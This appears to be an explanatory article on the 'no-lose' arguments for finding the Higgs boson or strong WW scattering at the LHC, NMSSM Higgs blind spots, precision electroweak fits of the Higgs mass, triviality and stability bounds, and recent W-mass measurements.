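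If no light particle stops the growth, W bosons scatter strongly above 1 TeV. Strong forces often produce resonances, which are short-lived particles that appear as peaks in the collision rate at a particular energy. To estimate where these would appear, Chanowitz first applied the unitarity condition to pion scattering. He obtained a limit of about 650 MeV, close to the 770 MeV mass of the ρ meson, a resonance of two pions. The same condition gives 1.75 TeV for W bosons, so he expected resonances between about 1 and 3 TeV. Rychkov gives the same range for technicolor, a family of theories in which a new strong force replaces the elementary Higgs field.

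However, a resonance can be too broad to recognise, or there may be none within reach. Butterworth, Cox and Forshaw's *WW scattering at the LHC* studies this problem by extending the low-energy amplitudes to higher energies with two mathematical methods that respect unitarity. It considers five cases. Three have a single resonance, which is spin-0 at 1 TeV, spin-1 at 1 TeV or spin-1 at 1.9 TeV. Another has two resonances, and the last has none. According to the paper's formulas, a 1 TeV spin-0 resonance has a width of about 330 GeV, while a 1 TeV spin-1 resonance has a width of only 55 GeV and makes a much sharper peak.

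The two methods gave similar results over large regions, but one of them had an extra parameter whose natural value nobody knew. For low values of this parameter, the resonances disappeared. A guarantee therefore could not rely on finding a peak, and experimenters also had to be able to detect a general excess of W boson pairs at high energy.

Some theorists proposed models with a fifth dimension, too small to notice, and conditions at its edges that break the electroweak symmetry. A W boson, Z boson or photon moving in the extra dimension would look to us like a heavier copy of the ordinary particle, and a smaller dimension would give heavier copies. Chanowitz explains that exchanging these copies cancels the growth of the scattering amplitude near 1 TeV, as a Higgs boson would, and can postpone the violation of unitarity to tens of TeV.

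The no-lose argument still holds despite this postponement, because the copies are new particles and have to appear in time to stop the growth. W boson scattering stays weak if the copies are light, but if they are heavier, the amplitude becomes large before they take effect, and physicists would observe strong scattering at the LHC. Chanowitz thought the data favoured the heavier version, which is harder to detect directly and affects other precise measurements less. He also noted that the leading model of this kind has an equivalent description in four dimensions, in which a technicolor force breaks the symmetry.

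Nobody could be sure that this list was complete, and Chanowitz thought there were undoubtedly possibilities "not yet imagined". The argument does not require a complete list of theories, though, because the amplitude must stop growing either while it is small or after W bosons have begun to scatter strongly. Experimenters therefore had to prepare for only two kinds of signal.

### Detecting strong scattering

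W bosons decay almost immediately, so nobody can make a beam of them. The LHC relies on quarks inside the colliding protons to emit W bosons, which may then collide with each other. Chanowitz's lecture gives a formula for the number of longitudinal W boson pairs that accompany each pair of colliding quarks. For W bosons that together carry at least about a third of the quarks' energy, the formula gives roughly four W pairs per million quark pairs. Most of the emitted W bosons have one of the two polarisations that light also has, and these are part of the background.

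Physicists measure amounts of collision data in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹), a unit proportional to the number of collisions. At its design collision rate, the LHC would record about 100 fb⁻¹ a year. Chanowitz estimated how much data the LHC would need in order to detect strong scattering or rule it out. With S signal events and B background events, he required

S/√B ≥ 5, S/√(S + B) ≥ 3 and S ≥ B

If S/√B is at least 5, the background alone will almost never fluctuate upwards enough to imitate the signal. The condition on S/√(S + B) guards against missing strong scattering because of a downward fluctuation. If an experiment meets this condition and detects only background, physicists can conclude that strong scattering is absent. Requiring S ≥ B protects against a wrong estimate of the background, which Chanowitz expected physicists to know to within about 30%.

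In the like-charge channel, the requirement to be able to exclude the signal often determined how much data the LHC needed. For a resonance at 2.5 TeV, Chanowitz found in one calculation that the LHC would need 105 fb⁻¹. After allowing for losses in the detector, this corresponds to about 12 signal events and 4 or 5 background events. S/√B is then about 5.7, which is above the minimum, while S/√(S + B) only just reaches 3. An experiment designed only to discover strong scattering would have needed about a quarter less data.

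Chanowitz concentrated on two of the ways strong scattering could appear. In the WZ channel, the collision produces a W boson and a Z boson that decay into three charged leptons (here electrons or muons) and a neutrino, which the detector cannot see. Only 1.4% of WZ pairs decay this way. In the like-charge channel, the collision produces two W⁺ or two W⁻ bosons, and about 5% of these pairs decay into two charged leptons with the same charge. This channel has less background because a quark and an antiquark cannot annihilate into two W bosons of the same charge.

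A resonance affects the two channels in opposite ways. In Chanowitz's models, the resonance resembles the ρ meson and has at most one unit of electric charge. It can decay into a W and a Z boson, producing a peak in the WZ channel, but not into two W⁺ bosons, whose total charge is two units. Two W⁺ bosons can still exchange the resonance, which weakens their scattering. A lighter resonance therefore increases the WZ signal and reduces the like-charge signal. As the resonance becomes heavier, its peak moves beyond the collider's reach, but the exchange also weakens and the like-charge signal recovers.

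Pion experiments support this picture. A formula without resonances describes the scattering of like-charge pions fairly well up to about 600 MeV, but predicts too much scattering at higher energies. A model that includes the ρ meson agrees with the data up to 1.2 GeV without any adjustable parameters, although Chanowitz thought the agreement at the highest energies was partly luck.

His 2004 estimates show how the two channels cover for each other:

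| Mass of the resonance | Data needed in the WZ channel | Data needed in the like-charge channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 TeV | 44 fb⁻¹ | 200 fb⁻¹ |
| 2.5 TeV | 320 fb⁻¹ | 150 fb⁻¹ |
| 4 TeV | No amount is enough | 110 fb⁻¹ |

For a resonance at 1.8 TeV, the WZ channel would show a signal in less than half a year at the design collision rate. At 4 TeV, the LHC could not reach the peak or distinguish the model from one without a resonance, but the like-charge channel would show the excess in a little over a year. The worst case is a resonance at 2.5 TeV, which is too heavy to produce many WZ events but still light enough to reduce the like-charge signal. This case requires 150 fb⁻¹ of data, which Chanowitz called the "no-lose" amount.

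That figure had risen as physicists learned more about the background. *Complementarity of Resonant and Nonresonant Strong WW Scattering at SSC and LHC* (Chanowitz, 1992) had compared the two channels for both colliders. *Complementarity of Resonant and Nonresonant Strong WW Scattering at the LHC* (Chanowitz and Kilgore, 1993) then used the comparison to estimate the minimum amount of data needed for a guarantee. According to *W+Z and W+γ∗ Backgrounds to Strong W+W+ Scattering at the LHC*, the first estimate was about 60 fb⁻¹ but omitted an important source of false signals. If a W⁺ and a Z boson decay into three charged leptons and the detector misses the negative one, the two positive leptons look just like those from a pair of W⁺ bosons.

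Every detector misses some leptons. Those that travel almost parallel to the beam escape through the ends, and those with very little momentum curl up in the magnetic field before they reach the instruments. Even a detector that detected every lepton within its range would need 105 fb⁻¹ of data in the worst case. If it detected 95% of them, it would need about 150 fb⁻¹, and at 90% about 200 fb⁻¹. The guarantee therefore depended on aspects of detector design unrelated to unitarity.

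Chanowitz warned that these estimates were simplified and optimistic, since they did not simulate a complete detector or the effects of many collisions happening at once. But he expected experimenters to improve on them once they had real data on which to test bolder methods, as had happened at LEP, where experimenters soon exceeded the sensitivity to a Higgs boson that early studies had predicted. Butterworth and colleagues developed one such improvement, a way to recognise a fast W boson that decays into quarks. The quarks produce two jets of particles so close together that they can look like one. Butterworth and colleagues concluded that, with these decays included, the LHC might be able to measure resonances after collecting 100 fb⁻¹ of data.

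### How a Higgs boson could escape detection

A Higgs boson below 1 TeV would usually be easier to find than strong scattering, but only if it decays into particles that experimenters can recognise. If it decayed into particles that pass through the detector without leaving a trace, experimenters could look for jets from the two quarks that emitted the colliding W bosons, and for a momentum imbalance due to the unseen particles.

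Decays into lighter scalar particles, which have no spin, are harder to detect. A Higgs boson interacts with other particles in proportion to their mass, and one of about 100 GeV is too light to decay into two ordinary W bosons. It usually decays into bottom quarks instead. Because it interacts only weakly with them, decays into two light scalars can easily dominate if they are possible. Each scalar then decays again, often into bottom quarks or tau leptons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The LHC would produce the Higgs boson as often as expected, but almost none of its decays would match the patterns that the standard searches were designed to find.

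Ellwanger, Gunion and Hugonie tested whether the LHC could still guarantee a discovery in the next-to-minimal supersymmetric Standard Model (NMSSM), which allows such decays. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that gives each known particle a partner with different spin. The simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model, the MSSM, has five Higgs bosons. Earlier studies had shown that the LHC would detect at least one of them for every allowed choice of its parameters, provided that the partners of the top quark were not too heavy and that Higgs bosons seldom decayed into partner particles. The NMSSM adds one more field and has seven Higgs bosons. Gunion, Haber and Moroi had found their blind spots in this theory in 1996, and those blind spots remained even with 600 fb⁻¹ of data.

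Ellwanger, Gunion and Hugonie (2001), in *Establishing a No-Lose Theorem for NMSSM Higgs Boson Discovery at the LHC*, searched for the parameter values that would make discovery hardest. The theory's Higgs bosons depend on six main parameters. After a rough survey, they examined about a billion combinations in the most difficult region. They calculated the masses and decays of the Higgs bosons for each combination and discarded those that LEP would already have detected. For the rest, they estimated the signal in each type of search. They assumed 300 fb⁻¹ of data and required a signal of 5σ, or five times a typical random fluctuation.

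About 250,000 combinations satisfied the existing constraints but stayed below 5σ in every individual search that the LHC experiments had studied in detail. Adding searches for Higgs bosons produced by colliding W bosons raised the signal to at least 10σ for every one of these combinations. However, the calculation excluded any combination in which a Higgs boson could decay into other Higgs bosons or into supersymmetric partners, so it established the guarantee only for cases without these decays.

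Ellwanger, Gunion and Hugonie studied the excluded cases in a later paper, *Difficult Scenarios for NMSSM Higgs Discovery at the LHC*. They found that decays from one Higgs boson to others are possible for most parameter choices. In most of these cases the standard searches still succeed, but in a small part of the range they all fail. The paper describes eight examples, each with a Higgs boson between 90 and 150 GeV that decays almost entirely into two lighter ones. They concluded that it was "not currently possible to claim a no-lose theorem" for the theory.

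The simpler MSSM avoids this problem because its Higgs masses are more closely related. If one type of Higgs boson in the MSSM could decay into two bosons of a lighter type, a third type would also be light, and LEP would have produced the two light types together in large numbers. The NMSSM's single extra field loosens these relations enough that the guarantee no longer holds.

The part of the guarantee that survived also became weaker. When they repeated the original calculation with newer detector studies, the strongest signal still exceeded 5σ for every combination, but for some it was no more than 7σ. They warned that some of these signals could fall below 5σ with less data or if the simulations were slightly optimistic. A guarantee of this kind has to be recalculated whenever estimates of detector performance change, while the unitarity limit depends only on the measured value of v.

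*Physics Interplay of the LHC and the ILC* found that the LHC could discover a Higgs boson in the difficult cases if experimenters learned to detect its decays into two light scalars. Ellwanger and colleagues proposed looking for collisions in which one scalar produces two jets and the other produces two tau leptons. In 2011, a year before the Higgs discovery, *Reinforcing the no-lose theorem for NMSSM Higgs discovery at the LHC* reported that there was still no conclusive evidence that the guarantee held for the whole theory. It investigated whether Higgs bosons produced together with bottom quarks might restore the guarantee.

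### What a null result would mean

The search for strong scattering is useful even if a Higgs boson is hidden, because the strength of the scattering indicates the mass of whatever stops the growth. Chanowitz expresses this as a simple estimate. If the new particles have a typical mass M, the amplitude levels off at a size of roughly

(M/1.75 TeV)²

Without a Higgs boson, the amplitude would reach this size at a collision energy of M. Measuring W boson scattering at high energy therefore shows whether the new particles are light or heavy, even if no experiment has identified one.

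Confirming that strong scattering is absent therefore sets an upper limit on the mass of the new particles, whereas most failed searches set a lower limit. Building a collider with much higher energy would be the wrong response, because the missing particle's mass is within the range that physicists have already searched.

Chanowitz used this to plan the next step after the LHC. If the LHC found strong scattering and no Higgs boson, physicists would look above 1 TeV for the particles responsible, perhaps with a much larger proton collider. If it found neither, they would search again below 1 TeV, perhaps with an electron collider, whose cleaner collisions make unusual decays easier to recognise. If it found a Higgs boson, they would still want to measure W boson scattering to check that the new particle stopped the growth.

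With 20 fb⁻¹ of data, physicists would not expect to see strong scattering in most of Chanowitz's models, so finding nothing would reveal little about the mass. With 150 fb⁻¹ and the detector performance he assumed, finding nothing would be informative even in the worst case. In the 1996 study, by comparison, 600 fb⁻¹ was still not enough to guarantee a Higgs discovery in the NMSSM. Physicists at the LHC might therefore establish that a light Higgs boson, or something like it, exists well before anyone could identify its decays.

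### How the argument shaped two colliders

Chanowitz explains that physicists could use the failure of the theory without a Higgs boson to calculate the energy and collision rate that an accelerator needs. Raising the energy gives more quarks enough energy to emit W bosons that collide above 1 TeV. It also makes the signal easier to separate from the main backgrounds, because the rate of strong scattering rises with the energy of the W bosons while those backgrounds fall. Raising the collision rate produces more of these rare events at a given energy.

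The United States chose high energy for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which its designers planned to run at 40 TeV in a new tunnel in Texas. In *Probing Electroweak Symmetry Breaking at the SSC*, Chanowitz applied the low-energy theorems for longitudinal W bosons to the SSC and called the result a "no-lose corollary". Congress cancelled the SSC in 1993, after construction had begun.

CERN had less freedom, because it planned to put the LHC in the tunnel it was building for LEP. *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017) is an interview by the historian Luisa Bonolis with Luciano Maiani, who later led CERN during part of the LHC's construction. It gives the most pressing reason for a machine after LEP as the search for the Higgs boson over the full range of masses that theory allowed, up to about 800 GeV. LEP could reach only a little above 110 GeV.

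The size of the tunnel and the strength of available magnets determined the LHC's maximum energy. Some member states wanted a narrow tunnel to keep LEP affordable, while others wanted room for a future proton collider. They compromised on a tunnel wide enough for one ring of superconducting magnets but not two. But two beams of protons need magnetic fields in opposite directions, which would normally require two rings. In 1985 Giorgio Brianti presented a design that put both beams in the same magnets. Planners expected the machine to be able to discover particles with masses up to about 2 TeV.

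The theorem therefore set only a minimum for the LHC's energy, and the tunnel limited it to a maximum that happened to be higher. Physicists also had other reasons to build the machine, including the search for supersymmetric particles. The LHC's energy was only about a third of the SSC's, so its designers compensated with a luminosity (a measure of collision rate) of 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, ten times that planned for the SSC.

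With this choice, more collisions happen at the same moment, and their debris can hide the low-momentum lepton that experimenters must find to reject false like-charge pairs. When Chanowitz called the LHC a "no-lose" accelerator in November 2011, he specified its design energy and collision rate. It was then running at 7 TeV, half its design energy.

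## Narrowing the expected mass with precision measurements

LEP's direct searches had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson lighter than about 114 GeV, but the unitarity limit, between about 700 GeV and 1 TeV, still left a wide range of masses to search. Physicists narrowed this range with precision electroweak fits, which find the Higgs mass at which the Standard Model best agrees with many precise measurements. These estimates were much tighter than the unitarity limit, but unlike the no-lose theorem, they assumed that no undiscovered particle other than the Higgs boson affected the measurements.

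### How an unseen particle changes measured quantities

A collider can produce a particle only if the collision supplies enough energy for its mass. The particle can still affect collisions at lower energies, because quantum theory adds the amplitudes for every way a process can happen, including those in which the particle appears only at an intermediate stage that no detector records. A W⁺ boson, for example, is too light to decay into a top quark and a bottom antiquark, but it can briefly turn into this pair and back. The diagram for this process contains a closed loop, and loops are the first corrections to the tree-level calculation.

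The effect of most heavy particles on precision measurements shrinks as their mass increases. The top quark and the Higgs boson are exceptions because, in the Standard Model, each interacts more strongly with the Higgs field the heavier it is.

The mass of the W boson shows how large loop corrections are. Physicists can calculate it from three quantities they know very precisely: the Fermi constant G_F, the Z boson's mass M_Z, and α, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Djouadi, in *The Anatomy of Electro-Weak Symmetry Breaking*, a review written shortly before the LHC started, gives the relation as

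M_W² (1 − M_W²/M_Z²) = πα(1 + Δr)/(√2 G_F)

where Δr contains all the loop corrections. Without them the W boson's mass would be 80.94 GeV. The measured value is 80.36 GeV, and the difference is about 75 times the present measurement error. The largest correction arises because electromagnetism is about 6% stronger at the energy of the Z boson's mass than at low energy. This alone would lower the W boson's mass to about 79.97 GeV. The top quark raises it again by about half a GeV, and smaller corrections, including the Higgs boson's, account for the rest.

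The top quark has this effect because it is about 40 times heavier than the bottom quark. A W boson turns into one quark of each type, while a Z boson turns into a quark and an antiquark of the same type. If the two types had equal masses, their loops would change the W and Z masses in the same proportion. Because the masses differ, the quantity ρ, which depends on the ratio of the W and Z masses, moves away from 1 by about

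Δρ = 3G_F m_t²/(8√2π²)

For a top quark mass m_t of 173 GeV, this is 0.9%. m_t appears squared because the dominant loop contains two interactions, each with a strength proportional to m_t.

A heavy Higgs boson shifts ρ in the opposite direction, by about

Δρ = −[3G_F M_W²/(8√2π²)] (s²/c²) ln(M_H²/M_W²)

where s and c are the sine and cosine of the weak mixing angle, the measured angle that relates the W and Z masses. Even for a Higgs boson of 1 TeV the shift is only about −0.3%. The Higgs boson's mass appears inside a logarithm, so doubling it always adds the same amount, whether from 100 to 200 GeV or from 400 to 800 GeV.

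Veltman discovered that the one-loop corrections contain no term proportional to M_H², a result known as the screening theorem. Such terms appear only at two loops, where an additional factor of the weak force's strength makes them small. They are absent at one loop because of the symmetry among the four components of the Higgs field. This symmetry keeps ρ equal to 1, and the Higgs boson affects ρ only through the part of the electroweak force that violates the symmetry and makes the Z boson heavier than the W boson.

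A logarithm remains because, in a theory without a Higgs boson, these corrections grow with the logarithm of the highest energy included in the calculation. A Higgs boson stops the growth at about its own mass, much as it does for W boson scattering, so the fits also become unreliable if the boson is very heavy. According to Djouadi, the two-loop and three-loop corrections to ρ are tiny for a Higgs mass of 400 GeV, but at about 1.2 TeV the three-loop correction is comparable to the one-loop correction.

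### From the Higgs mass to the W mass

For Higgs masses between 75 and 375 GeV, a simple formula in Djouadi's review reproduces the full calculation of the W boson's mass to within 1 MeV, a thousandth of a GeV. If everything except the Higgs mass stays fixed, the change from the prediction at 100 GeV is

−57.3 L − 8.0 L² MeV, where L = ln(M_H/100 GeV)

The second coefficient is ten times larger in the review's table. This appears to be a misprint, since it disagrees with the review's own formula for a heavy Higgs boson.

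| Higgs boson's mass | Change in the predicted W mass | Change compared with the 2026 measurement error of 7.7 MeV |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GeV | 0 | – |
| 200 GeV | −44 MeV | 6 times the error |
| 1,000 GeV | About −170 MeV | About 22 times the error |

The last row lies outside the formula's range. Extending the formula to it gives −174 MeV, while switching to the formula for a heavy Higgs boson above 375 GeV gives about −165 MeV.

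The predicted W mass also depends on the top quark's mass. Raising the top quark's mass from 175 to 201 GeV raises the predicted W mass by as much as raising the Higgs mass from 100 GeV to 1 TeV lowers it. An error of 1 GeV in the top quark's mass shifts the prediction by about 6 MeV. In 2004 the error was 4.3 GeV, which made the predicted W mass uncertain by about 27 MeV, more than half the shift caused by raising the Higgs mass from 100 to 200 GeV.

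A fit therefore combines the W mass with other measurements. The most useful is the square of the sine of the weak mixing angle, which experimenters obtain from how Z bosons form and decay. Doubling the Higgs mass from 100 to 200 GeV raises this number by 0.00036. The average of all measurements in 2004 had an error of 0.00016.

### Predicting the top quark's mass

Since the top quark's effect grows with the square of its mass, physicists could estimate that mass before anyone had produced the particle. *Searching for Higgs* (Schlatter and Zerwas, 2011) describes this as a successful prediction. In 1994 a combined fit to data from LEP and other experiments gave about 178 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 11 GeV from measurement errors and nearly 20 GeV from the unknown Higgs mass, which the fit allowed to vary between 60 GeV and 1 TeV.

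In 1995 CDF and D0, the two experiments at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, announced that they had discovered the top quark. CDF measured its mass as 176 GeV, with an error of about 13 GeV, and D0 measured 199 GeV, with an error of about 30 GeV. Both results agreed with the prediction. If the top quark's mass had been 120 GeV instead of 175 GeV, the predicted W mass would have been nearly 300 MeV lower, and no allowed Higgs mass could have compensated.

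The discovery gave physicists good reason to trust the loop calculations and let them use the top quark's measured mass as an input when estimating the Higgs boson's. The 1994 fit showed why the Higgs mass would be harder to estimate than the top quark's. Changing the assumed Higgs mass by a factor of 17 had moved the predicted top quark mass by only about 10% in either direction, so even a small error in the measured top quark mass would cause a large error in the estimated Higgs mass.

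Modern data make the same test more precise. In *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026) left out all direct measurements of the top quark's mass and inferred it from the other data, which now include the measured Higgs mass. They obtained 173.6 ± 1.5 GeV, compared with a direct measurement of 172.5 ± 0.6 GeV.

### Fifteen years of estimates for the Higgs boson

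To estimate the Higgs mass, physicists choose a trial value and predict every measured quantity, adjusting the less certain inputs within their errors. They take the difference between each prediction and its measurement, divide it by the error, square it, and add up the results to get a total called χ². They repeat the calculation for other trial masses, and the mass with the smallest χ² is the best estimate. The error range extends to the masses at which χ² is 1 above its minimum, and it has roughly a 68% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions are correct. The 95% upper limit lies above this range.

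Most of the published estimates came from the LEP Electroweak Working Group, which combined results from LEP and other colliders.

| Year | Best estimate, where quoted | 95% upper limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | About 420 GeV | LEP Electroweak Working Group |
| 2002 | – | 196 GeV | LEP Electroweak Working Group |
| 2005 (data from 2004) | 114 +69/−45 GeV | 260 GeV | Djouadi |
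| 2008 | 76 +36/−24 GeV | 144 GeV | Söldner-Rembold |
| 2011 | 92 +34/−26 GeV | 161 GeV | Schlatter and Zerwas |
| 2012 | – | 152 GeV | Junk and Juste |

*Standard Model Higgs Searches* (Söldner-Rembold, 2008) gives the 2008 figures, and *Review of Physics Results from the Tevatron* (Junk and Juste, 2015) gives the last limit before the discovery. The upward errors are larger than the downward ones because the measurements depend on the logarithm of the mass, so the errors are easier to compare as factors. The 2005 estimate was uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and by 2011 the factor was about 1.4.

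The limit rose from 196 to 260 GeV mainly because the average measured mass of the top quark had increased from about 175 ± 5 GeV to 178 ± 4.3 GeV. By the formula above, a top quark 3 GeV heavier raises the predicted W mass by about 19 MeV. The Higgs boson has to be more than a third heavier to bring the prediction back to the measured value. Djouadi reports that the new top quark mass raised the best estimate of the Higgs mass by several tens of GeV. Later measurements put the top quark's mass at about 173 GeV, and the limit fell again. Smaller revisions of the inputs moved it to 161 and then 152 GeV.

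LEP's direct search also raised the upper limit, by excluding masses below 114 GeV. In 2008 the best estimate was 76 GeV, which LEP had already excluded. Söldner-Rembold gives a limit of 144 GeV when the fit ignores the direct search and 182 GeV when it includes it. Removing the masses below 114 GeV leaves only the upper part of the probability distribution, so the mass that cuts off its highest 5% rises without any new evidence for a heavy Higgs boson. Junk and Juste's limit rises from 152 to 171 GeV for the same reason.

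### What the fit assumes

The fit's most important assumption is that only Standard Model particles appear in the loops and that a single Higgs boson interacts with them exactly as the theory requires. Another particle could shift the W boson's mass or the mixing angle by as much as the Higgs boson does, and the fit would wrongly count that shift as an effect of the Higgs boson.

A fit also needs accurate inputs, some of which physicists cannot calculate from theory alone. The strength of electromagnetism at the Z boson's mass depends on loops of light quarks, which interact too strongly at low energy for perturbation theory, so physicists derive their contribution from measurements of electron-positron collisions that produce strongly interacting particles. Some of these measurements disagree, and Fischer and colleagues found that using data from one recent experiment, CMD-3, for part of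 the input would lower the inferred Higgs mass by 5 GeV. They also add 0.5 GeV to the error on the top quark's mass, because the mass that experiments reconstruct from its decay products is not exactly the mass used in the loop calculations.

Finally, the theoretical predictions leave out corrections that nobody has calculated yet, which makes the predicted W mass uncertain by about 4 MeV. This has become a significant part of the prediction's total uncertainty, which is 6.1 MeV in the 2026 fit.

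### Conflicting asymmetries and hidden particles

Chanowitz objected to the early estimates because they averaged two key measurements that disagreed. Both measure the weak mixing angle using the difference in how strongly the Z boson interacts with left-handed particles, whose spin points against their motion, and right-handed particles, whose spin points along it. At Stanford, the SLD experiment compared how often left-handed and right-handed electrons produced Z bosons. LEP's experiments counted how many bottom quarks from Z decays went forwards, in the direction of the electron beam, and how many went backwards.

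According to Djouadi, the SLD and bottom quark results differed by about three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a random error). The SLD result and the W boson's mass implied a light Higgs boson, while the bottom quark result implied a heavier one. Physicists arrived at an expected Higgs mass of about 114 GeV only by averaging these measurements. The measurements of the mixing angle had only a 6% probability of differing this much by chance.

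Discarding the bottom quark result would not have solved the problem, because the remaining data gave a Higgs mass that LEP had already excluded. With the top quark's mass at 175 GeV, those data gave a best estimate of about 45 GeV and only a 5% probability of a mass above 114 GeV. The higher top quark mass of 2004 reduced this conflict but did not remove it. If the bottom quark result was correct, the Z boson probably interacted with bottom quarks in a way the Standard Model does not allow. Djouadi thought a statistical fluctuation or an experimental problem was more likely than new physics, because changing the Z boson's interaction enough to explain the asymmetry would spoil the agreement with other measurements of bottom quarks.

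Chanowitz also argued that new physics could permit almost any Higgs mass. For example, a heavy Higgs boson lowers ρ, but a new pair of particles with unequal masses can raise it, as the top and bottom quarks do. The measurements would then look like those expected from a light Higgs boson. Djouadi agrees that such models exist but considers them contrived, because the new effects must have the right size and sign without disturbing any other measurement. Early versions of technicolor did not meet this requirement, because their corrections added to those of a heavy Higgs boson instead of cancelling them.

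Most models that reconcile a heavy Higgs boson with the precision measurements also predict new particles light enough for the next colliders to find. For example, a heavier relative of the Z boson could cancel the effect of a heavy Higgs boson, but only if its mass were below about 1.5 TeV. The possibility of such particles makes the estimate of the Higgs mass less certain, but it doesn't weaken the case for building the LHC, because the particles that skewed the fit would themselves have been something new to discover.

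Later measurements have removed much of the objection about the asymmetries. The two results still disagree. In the 2026 fit, the bottom quark asymmetry is 2.3 standard deviations from its best-fit value, and the SLD result is 2.0 standard deviations away in the opposite direction. But physicists now depend on them less, because experiments at the Tevatron and the LHC have measured the same mixing angle with a combined error of 0.00021. Their value is almost identical to the average of the older results.

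The overall fit has a p-value of 0.68, which means that if the Standard Model is correct, 68% of such sets of measurements would fit it less well than the real ones do. The inference of a light Higgs boson therefore no longer depends on averaging two conflicting measurements, although two new effects could still be cancelling each other.

### How the estimate differs from the unitarity limit

Physicists planning a search could use the fit to precision measurements to decide which masses to search first, and the unitarity limit to decide how high in energy they might have to go. The fit estimated the Higgs boson's mass assuming the Standard Model, whereas the unitarity limit also covered the case in which no Higgs boson exists.

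The fit's upper limit rose by 64 GeV between 2002 and 2005 because the measured mass of one particle increased by about 2%, whereas new data had not changed the unitarity limit since 1977. Even if every assumption behind a fit is correct, a 95% upper limit will be too low about one time in twenty.

If the LHC had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson at every mass up to 300 GeV, the result would have contradicted the fits, but physicists could not have used the fits to work out at what energy they would find whatever was missing. A limit from such a fit is therefore not a test scale, even though this one was several times lower than the unitarity limit and turned out to be correct.

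### Bounds from triviality and vacuum stability

Two other arguments limit the Higgs mass without using a precision fit. Both follow from the way λ, the strength with which the Higgs field acts on itself, changes with energy. Loops of Higgs bosons make λ grow. If these are the only loops included, its value at an energy Q is

λ(Q) = λ(v) / [1 − (3λ(v)/4π²) ln(Q²/v²)]

At some energy the denominator reaches zero and λ becomes infinite. Perturbation theory fails before that point, so either new physics must appear or the Higgs field becomes strongly interacting. Only setting λ to zero avoids this at every energy, but then the Higgs field would not interact with itself. Physicists call a theory without interactions trivial, so the resulting limit is known as the triviality bound.

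In practice nobody requires the Standard Model to work at every energy. Physicists choose an energy Λ up to which they assume that it holds without new particles. As Schlatter and Zerwas explain, λ then stays finite only if

M_H² < 8π²v²/[3 ln(Λ²/v²)]

For Λ = 10¹⁶ GeV, the formula gives an upper limit of about 160 GeV on the Higgs boson's mass. It can also be used to calculate Λ from the mass. If the boson had a mass of 300 GeV, the theory would have to change at or below about 1,700 TeV, and if it had a mass of 500 GeV, at or below about 6 TeV. A sufficiently heavy Higgs boson would thus have given physicists another energy by which the theory had to change, but they could calculate that energy only after measuring the boson's mass.

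The lowest meaningful choice of Λ is the Higgs boson's own mass. Djouadi gives a bound of about 700 GeV for this choice, close to the unitarity limit. Perturbation theory is unreliable for such a strong interaction, so physicists have also simulated the theory on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. These simulations work even when λ is large, and they give a similar limit of 640 GeV.

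Top quark loops instead make λ decrease with energy. This slows the growth of a large λ and loosens the triviality bound somewhat. If the Higgs boson is light, however, λ starts small and can become negative. The Higgs field would then have less energy at some very large value than at v, making the vacuum (the state of empty space) unstable. A stable vacuum requires a Higgs boson heavier than about 70 GeV if the Standard Model holds up to 1 TeV, and heavier than about 130 GeV if it holds up to 10¹⁶ GeV.

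Requiring complete stability may be too strict, because our vacuum could be unstable but have a lifetime longer than the present age of the universe. Djouadi notes that the lower bound then becomes much weaker, and disappears entirely if Λ is about 1 TeV.

Schlatter and Zerwas combine both bounds for a theory that holds up to about 10¹⁶ GeV, where some theorists expect the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces to merge. After including theoretical uncertainties, they find that the Higgs mass must be between 124 and 180 GeV. The fit's upper limit of 161 GeV narrowed this range to 124–161 GeV, and the measured mass of 125 GeV lies just above the lower end.

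That agreement is less impressive than it looks because it assumes that the Standard Model holds up to 10¹⁶ GeV, a trillion times the collision energy at which the Higgs boson was discovered. No experiment has tested this. A mass of 250 GeV would have shown only that new physics must enter at a lower energy. The unitarity limit does not depend on any assumption about such high energies.

### The fits since the discovery

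Now that the Higgs boson has been found, physicists use precision fits to test whether the Standard Model is consistent. They leave the measured Higgs mass out of the fit and check whether the mass inferred from the other data agrees with it. The 2026 fit by Fischer and colleagues gives 112 +19/−17 GeV, uncertain by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. The measured mass is 0.7 standard deviations away. The difference was 1.7 standard deviations in their previous analysis, and most of the improvement comes from new LHC measurements of the W mass and the mixing angle.

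One measurement, reported by CDF in 2022 from Tevatron data, disagrees with the fits. It put the W boson mass at 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, whereas the fits at the time predicted 80,353 ± 6 MeV. The difference of about 80 MeV is roughly seven times the combined error, and is larger than physicists would have expected from CDF's disagreement with any previous measurement.

A heavier W boson implies a lighter Higgs boson. *Global Electroweak Fit Constraints on the Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Zouhair, 2026) reproduces fits from an earlier study that illustrate this. With the average W mass from 2021, the inferred Higgs mass is about 92 GeV. With CDF's value, it falls to about 42 GeV, with an error of about 10 GeV. LEP had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson of that mass long before.

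Once the measured Higgs mass is included, the fit's other inputs must shift to accommodate CDF's W mass. If the top quark's measured mass is left out, CDF's result implies a top quark mass of about 184 GeV, more than 10 GeV above the measured value. The minimum χ² rises from 18.7 to 64.5, whereas a good fit would give about 16. If CDF is right, the Standard Model is missing something. Zouhair considers a second Higgs field, whose additional particles could raise the W mass if their masses differ enough from one another.

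The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*, independently measured the mass with similar precision at the LHC. It selected 117 million events in which a W boson appeared to decay into a muon and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes the detector, so experimenters can't determine the W boson's mass from a single event. They infer it from the distribution of the muons' momentum perpendicular to the beam, which peaks at about half the W boson's mass. This method requires them to understand both their detector and how W bosons form.

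The team calibrated the detector to a few parts in 100,000 using decays of a well-measured particle, the J/ψ, into two muons. It then tested the method on Z bosons by ignoring one of the two muons from each decay, as if it were a neutrino, and obtained a mass consistent with LEP's much more precise value. A random offset of up to 500 MeV hid the result from the analysts until the procedures were final.

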